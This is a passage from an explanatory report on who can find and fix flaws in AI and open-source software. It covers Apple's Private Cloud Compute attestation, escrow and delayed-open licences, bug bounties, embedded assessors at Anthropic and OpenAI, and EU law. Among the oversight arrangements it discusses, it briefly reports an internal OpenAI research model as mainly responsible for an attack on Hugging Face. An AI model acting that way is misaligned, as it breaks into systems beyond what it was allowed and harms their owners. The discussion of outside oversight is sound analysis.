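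People still have to judge whether the proof covers what they care about. For one library for RISC-V chips, Claude proved that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error. The proof covers only inputs up to a set size and programs that run one task at a time. It does not cover applications that use the library in ways the test programs don't. A proof about memory also doesn't show that a library gives correct answers or checks passwords properly. If the code changes, somebody has to repeat the proof. A proof about LiteLLM's public source would not have protected people who installed the malicious package in March, because that package contained different code.

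### Who does the remaining work

People still have to decide whether a report matters, whether a patch removes the cause and whether to accept it. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants for open-source security, which its Alpha-Omega initiative and OpenSSF will manage. The money came from leading AI providers, according to OpenSSF (2026). OpenAI has separately committed $17 million in direct support and credits for its own models. The credits cost OpenAI less than their list price and don't pay volunteers to review patches.

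$12.5 million would pay for about 60 engineers for a year, assuming each costs $200,000. If they only wrote patches for the 4,458 reports from Anthropic that had none in November, they would have about three working days for each, which is probably enough for many flaws. But newly hired engineers can't approve changes to a project whose maintainers don't know them, and new reports keep arriving.

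Offers of staff may therefore help more than their size suggests, provided the staff take over work that maintainers would otherwise do. Trail of Bits committed its entire security research organisation to the start of Patch the Planet, and it gives each selected project an engineer for a week. OpenSSF promises people who will check reports and patches from cyber reasoning systems before maintainers see them. Both arrangements reduce the number of bad patches a maintainer has to read. However, the Trail of Bits engineer leaves after a week, while the maintainer has to support an accepted patch for years.

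Companies may also repair their own copies of open-source components and keep the fixes to themselves. Until now they have had a selfish reason to send a fix upstream, because otherwise they had to reapply it to every new version. AI agents make reapplying it much less work, but sending it upstream still means writing an explanation, waiting for a busy maintainer and perhaps revealing the flaw before the company's own customers have updated. A vendor might even advertise its private fixes as a reason to buy its version.

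Open-source licences do little to prevent this. Permissive licences let a company keep its changes secret. Even the GPL does not require a company to send a fix to the original project, and a company that only runs the program on its own servers need not share anything. Nobody seems to have counted the fixes that companies keep private, so the size of the problem is unknown. The laboratories' programmes described here send their fixes to the original projects, and Trail of Bits reports the patches that projects have accepted separately from those it has only written.

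A private fix can leave everyone else worse off than no fix. If a vendor ships it in a product that customers install, attackers can compare the old and new compiled files, as Mythos Preview did with Windows, and learn about a flaw that the public version still has. The council would then be running a component with a flaw that attackers know about but nobody has reported to the component's maintainers.

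## Arrangements between fully open and fully closed

A vendor can keep its code and weights private and still let outsiders do part of the repair work. Apple publishes the compiled software of its AI servers so that anyone can test it. Other vendors show source code to selected customers, and this autumn Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside assessors work in their offices. Nobel and colleagues judge openness layer by layer, but even within a single layer, outsiders may be able to carry out only some stages of the repair loop.

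### A closed service that outsiders can check

Private Cloud Compute (PCC) runs Apple's AI features when a task is too demanding for a phone or laptop. If a council employee asks an iPhone to summarise a resident's email, the phone sends the email to PCC, where a server has to decrypt it before a model can read it. With an ordinary hosted service, the council would have to trust the vendor's account of what the server does with the email. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a design in which the phone checks part of that account itself.

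For each version of the server software, Apple calculates a measurement, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software, and adds it to a public log. Nobody can remove an entry without leaving evidence. Before the phone sends anything, each candidate server presents an attestation, a statement signed by the server's hardware that gives the measurement of the software it is running. The phone encrypts the email only for servers whose measurements appear in the log. If an Apple engineer secretly installed a version that copied emails, phones would not send email to that server. The servers also have no remote login and no general-purpose logging, and the keys that encrypt their storage change at every restart.

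Apple promises to publish each compiled version within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if the relevant software updates are available. A version can therefore handle people's emails for almost three months before outsiders can examine it, although Apple could not later deny having listed it. The delay can also help security by letting Apple install a fix on all its servers before attackers can compare the old and new files, so publication need not create a patch gap.

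In October 2024 Apple released tools for running a virtual copy of a PCC server on a Mac. According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, researchers can download each release, check the log, and modify and debug the software. They can also read the source code of some important components under a limited-use licence. They can't put a modified version on Apple's servers, and iPhones would reject it if they did. So outsiders can find a fault, confirm much of it and later see whether Apple has logged a new version, but only Apple can issue the fix.

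### What outsiders found, and what attestation leaves out

*Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) analysed the software on Apple's devices and tested the service. The devices used the protocol Apple describes, and the answers showed no sign of depending on earlier requests. But the servers accepted some supposedly single-use access tokens more than once. They also skipped a signature check on another kind of token, although Apple's published source code includes that check.

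These faults did not let strangers use the service without a valid token, and the researchers did not report any leaked emails. The mismatch with the published source matters more than the faults, because someone who had only read the source would have believed that the check was active. Apple publishes only part of the source, and nobody outside the company can rebuild the compiled software from it to check that they match. Dittmar and colleagues also found that the device decides whether to use PCC without telling the user and has no setting to keep every AI task local.

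Attestation shows which program a server is running, but not whether that program keeps people's data. To demonstrate this, Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, built two small servers that imitate PCC's checks and gave each the same 27 photographs. Both returned identical processed pictures, but one kept nothing while the other kept about 48 kilobytes of data per photograph, enough to reconstruct a 64-by-64-pixel version almost perfectly. Both servers passed the checks because their programs were in the approved log.

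The experiment does not show that Apple keeps photographs, and Husain and Nguyen don't suggest that it does. The experiment also leaves out an important protection, which is that researchers can download Apple's real software and look for a hidden function of this kind. But they may have to search for it in compiled files, up to 90 days after the program enters the log.

In June 2026 Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres, where it runs on Intel processors and NVIDIA chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that Apple keeps complete control of the software and that attestation for the most sensitive components relies on hardware from at least two independent vendors. As Husain and Nguyen point out, users now also depend on several other companies' hardware, firmware and supply chains. The trade publication Converge Digest is therefore too generous when it concludes, in *Apple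 Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026), that the move does not transfer trust to Google.

Vendors can also hire auditors to examine what the public can't see. NCC Group (2025) spent 85 person-days reviewing Private AI Compute, Google's similar service, and Ernst & Young examined Apple's controls for setting up PCC servers (Apple, *Management’s Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls*, 2025). An audit covers a particular version or period, and the next update may undo what the auditor approved. *Attestable Audit* (2026) proposes cryptographically tying the result of an audit of undisclosed source code to the exact program a server is running. Customers would know that the result applied to the version they were using, but they would still depend on the audit having checked for the right faults.

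### Source code under contract, in escrow or after a delay

Some vendors let outsiders read source code on strict terms. Microsoft has long shown Windows code to governments that join its security programme. Apple lets anyone download the source of corecrypto, its encryption library, and compile and run it for 90 days, but only to check that it is secure and works correctly. A researcher who finds a flaw can prove it exists but can't give anyone a corrected copy. Readers who can't rebuild the product from the source also have to trust that it was built from the code they were shown.

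Under an escrow agreement, a vendor deposits its source code with a neutral agent, who releases it to the customer if the vendor goes bankrupt or stops supporting the product. Until then, the agreement doesn't let the customer carry out any more of the repair loop itself. Once it has the code, the customer can in principle carry out the whole loop on its own machines, but the deposit may be out of date or lack the tools needed to build the program, and the council would have to find a programmer who could learn an unfamiliar system quickly. Escrow also helps little when a vendor is merely slow. The customers of the closed inference server in the earlier example, who waited 600 hours for a release, would probably have had no right to the code.

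Delayed open source publication gives users more rights. Under the Business Source License, which the database company MariaDB introduced, anyone can read and modify the code immediately, but the vendor restricts some commercial uses. Each version becomes open source after a set time, at most four years. The Functional Source License shortens this to two years and mainly prohibits competing products. A council using software on those terms could fix a flaw and run the corrected version the same day.

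For a few years, such licences prevent a competitor from taking over a neglected product and selling repaired copies to everyone. Part of the problem remains after the delay ends. Volunteers may maintain the old version once it is open, but they have to write their own fixes because the vendor's newer ones are still under the restrictive licence.

### An open harness around a closed model

If the council connected Goose, the open-source harness, to Claude, it could carry out every stage of repair on the harness but none on the model. With an open harness, users could have found and reversed the prompt change behind some of last spring's complaints about Claude Code, but they could not have done the same for the server faults of August 2025.

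The council also can't change filters on the vendor's side, although vetted access may relax such limits for approved defenders. When Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic added a filter that sends suspicious security requests to the more conservative Opus 4.8, according to the newsletter Resilient Cyber (2026). Anthropic acknowledged that it catches harmless coding and debugging more often than before. However, an open harness makes it easier to switch to another model, which is sometimes the fastest repair.

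### Paying and protecting researchers

A bug bounty pays researchers for finding and verifying flaws but leaves the fix to the vendor. For PCC, Apple offers up to $1 million for a remote attack that lets the attacker run any code with any privileges, and up to $50,000 for an accidental disclosure of data caused by a configuration mistake. A bounty usually also gives researchers permission to test, which can matter as much as the money because testing without permission may break the vendor's terms or the law.

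In the United States, section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act generally prohibits people from bypassing technical locks on copyrighted software, even on machines they own. Every three years the Librarian of Congress grants exemptions. The current ones, which run from October 2024 to October 2027, allow good-faith security research on lawfully acquired devices, and the repair of vehicles, medical devices and products designed mainly for consumers. The council's inference server probably doesn't count as a consumer product. The exemptions cover only the act of bypassing a lock, so someone who works out how to repair a locked device may still break the law by selling a tool that lets others do the same.

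In the 2024 round, the Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption for researchers who test AI models for bias and other harmful behaviour. It concluded that their main obstacle was companies' control over their own platforms, for example through account bans, rather than the ban on breaking digital locks. This is true of hosted models, so copyright exemptions can do little for people who study them. The Justice Department has said since 2022 that it will not prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal anti-hacking law, but companies can still sue. Researchers therefore still benefit from written promises not to sue, like the one HackerOne drafted for AI testing.

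### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. A month later OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire for a pilot. The most detailed terms are in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

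| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six people, with ongoing access | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks from early December |
| What they may see | Internal tools and information, much as an employee would | A handful of models, including at least one used only inside OpenAI, with their raw reasoning; selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents |
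| What they may publish | Their conclusions, without a veto, after any redactions Anthropic requires | Their report, after any redactions, but no results about internal-only models |
| What they may say about the limits | Whether Anthropic used its right to redact, and whether findings depended on what it removed | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected the conclusions |

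Apollo Research says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that it will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo has argued that outsiders who test only a finished model arrive too late. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the break-in at Hugging Face as an example, since the problem arose well before any final version existed. Apollo was already seeking this kind of role, but its argument fits the account of OpenAI, which attributes most of the attack to an internal research model.

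METR's first results show that closer access can give assessors better evidence without automatically giving the public more to check, because assessors who see more secrets have more for the company to redact. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. An earlier review, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), had much weaker terms. The reviewers worked from a single internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing.

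OpenAI's pilot is narrower than Anthropic's arrangement. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that OpenAI has not kept the promise.

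Transluce can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. If they disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted findings. The published terms do not give Transluce the power to order OpenAI to fix a fault.

Gyges (2026) makes a similar objection to the other arrangement in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR is too small, is too close to Anthropic's staff, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. He wrote this a month before Anthropic announced its terms. Anthropic has since given up the veto, which answers part of the objection because METR can now embarrass it in public. But METR can only report, not order changes as a bank supervisor can, and readers can't see much of the evidence behind its reports.

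### Inspection without repair, and access as attack surface

| Arrangement | Can outsiders find and confirm a fault? | Can they fix it for themselves? | Who gets a fix to everyone? | Can outsiders check the installed fix? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private Cloud Compute | Yes, mostly from compiled files | Only on a virtual copy | Apple | Partly, through the log and published files |
| Source shown under contract | Yes, if the vendor admits them | No | The vendor | Only if they can rebuild the program |
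| Escrow, before release | No more than any customer | No | The vendor | No |
| Escrow, after release | Yes | Yes | Nobody, so each customer repairs its own copy | Yes |
| Source published now, open later | Yes | Yes, for permitted uses | The vendor, and others after the delay | Yes |
| Open harness, closed model | In the harness | In the harness | The harness's maintainers; the vendor for the model | In the harness |
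| Bug bounty | Yes, within its rules | No | The vendor | Sometimes |
| Embedded assessors | Yes, within the agreed scope | No | The vendor | If the vendor lets them |

Most of these arrangements let outsiders inspect a program but not change it, so, as supporters of open software object, outsiders cannot repair it. How much this matters depends on where the software runs. Apple's users would not want strangers installing their own fixes on its servers, and outsiders can add little when the vendor of a hosted service responds within hours. But if a council runs a program on its own machines and the vendor has lost interest in it, the right to change the program may be the only way to get a fix.

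Vendors object that any outside access adds attack surface. They are right under the formal definition whenever an assessor gets an account, because the account is another way in. The leak at Mercor also showed that an outside company can expose a laboratory's secrets. Both laboratories limit this risk by making assessors use company equipment on company premises, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) and Transluce describe. Six more people add little risk at a company that already trusts thousands of employees.

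Publishing PCC's software gives attackers a program to study, which other hosted vendors never do, though it opens no new network port and a researcher's virtual copy contains no users' emails. Mythos Preview's results on Windows suggest that attackers could learn a good deal from the program. Apple accepts this risk in exchange for outside checks. A vendor with weaker defences, or too few engineers to act on outsiders' reports, might reasonably decide against publishing.

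### Who has to repair under European law

When only the vendor can repair a product, the law can still require the vendor to do so. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any flaw in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours of learning of the flaw, fuller details within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The rule also covers products already on the market.

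The duty to repair starts later, on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers must then deal with flaws without delay and provide free security updates for a support period, normally at least five years. The Act sets no fixed deadline for repairs, so it would not guarantee a better result in the council's 600-hour example, but it would make abandoning a product after two years harder for a vendor. A council in Britain would benefit only indirectly, if the vendor ships the same updates there as in the EU.

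From December 2027, the Act will also require a manufacturer that finds a flaw in an open-source component of its product to tell the component's maintainers and share any fix it has written. This duty applies to companies that sell products, so a company that only runs vLLM on its own servers could still keep its fix private. The Act generally doesn't cover online services that are not part of a product, so it probably leaves out a hosted model that people use only through a web page.

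Volunteers who publish code without a commercial purpose have no duties under the Act. Foundations and companies that support open-source projects for commercial use without selling them as products are "stewards", and have lighter duties than sellers. Stewards must have a written security policy and cooperate with the authorities, and they must report exploited flaws to the extent that they take part in development. They face no fines and don't have to promise five years of updates. The cost of repair therefore falls mainly on the companies that sell products containing the code. This seems fair, but it doesn't help projects with no commercial users.

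The EU's AI Act regulates models but creates no comparable duty to repair them. Its rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Developers who release a model under a free and open licence, and publish its weights and basic information about its architecture and use, are exempt from some of the technical documentation. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, whether or not they publish the weights.

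None of this entitles a user to a correction when a model gives the wrong deadline for a housing appeal. But the Commission's guidelines leave room for users to correct the model themselves. Someone who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used in the original training. A council that retrained its open-weight model on a few hundred housing questions would use a tiny fraction of that.
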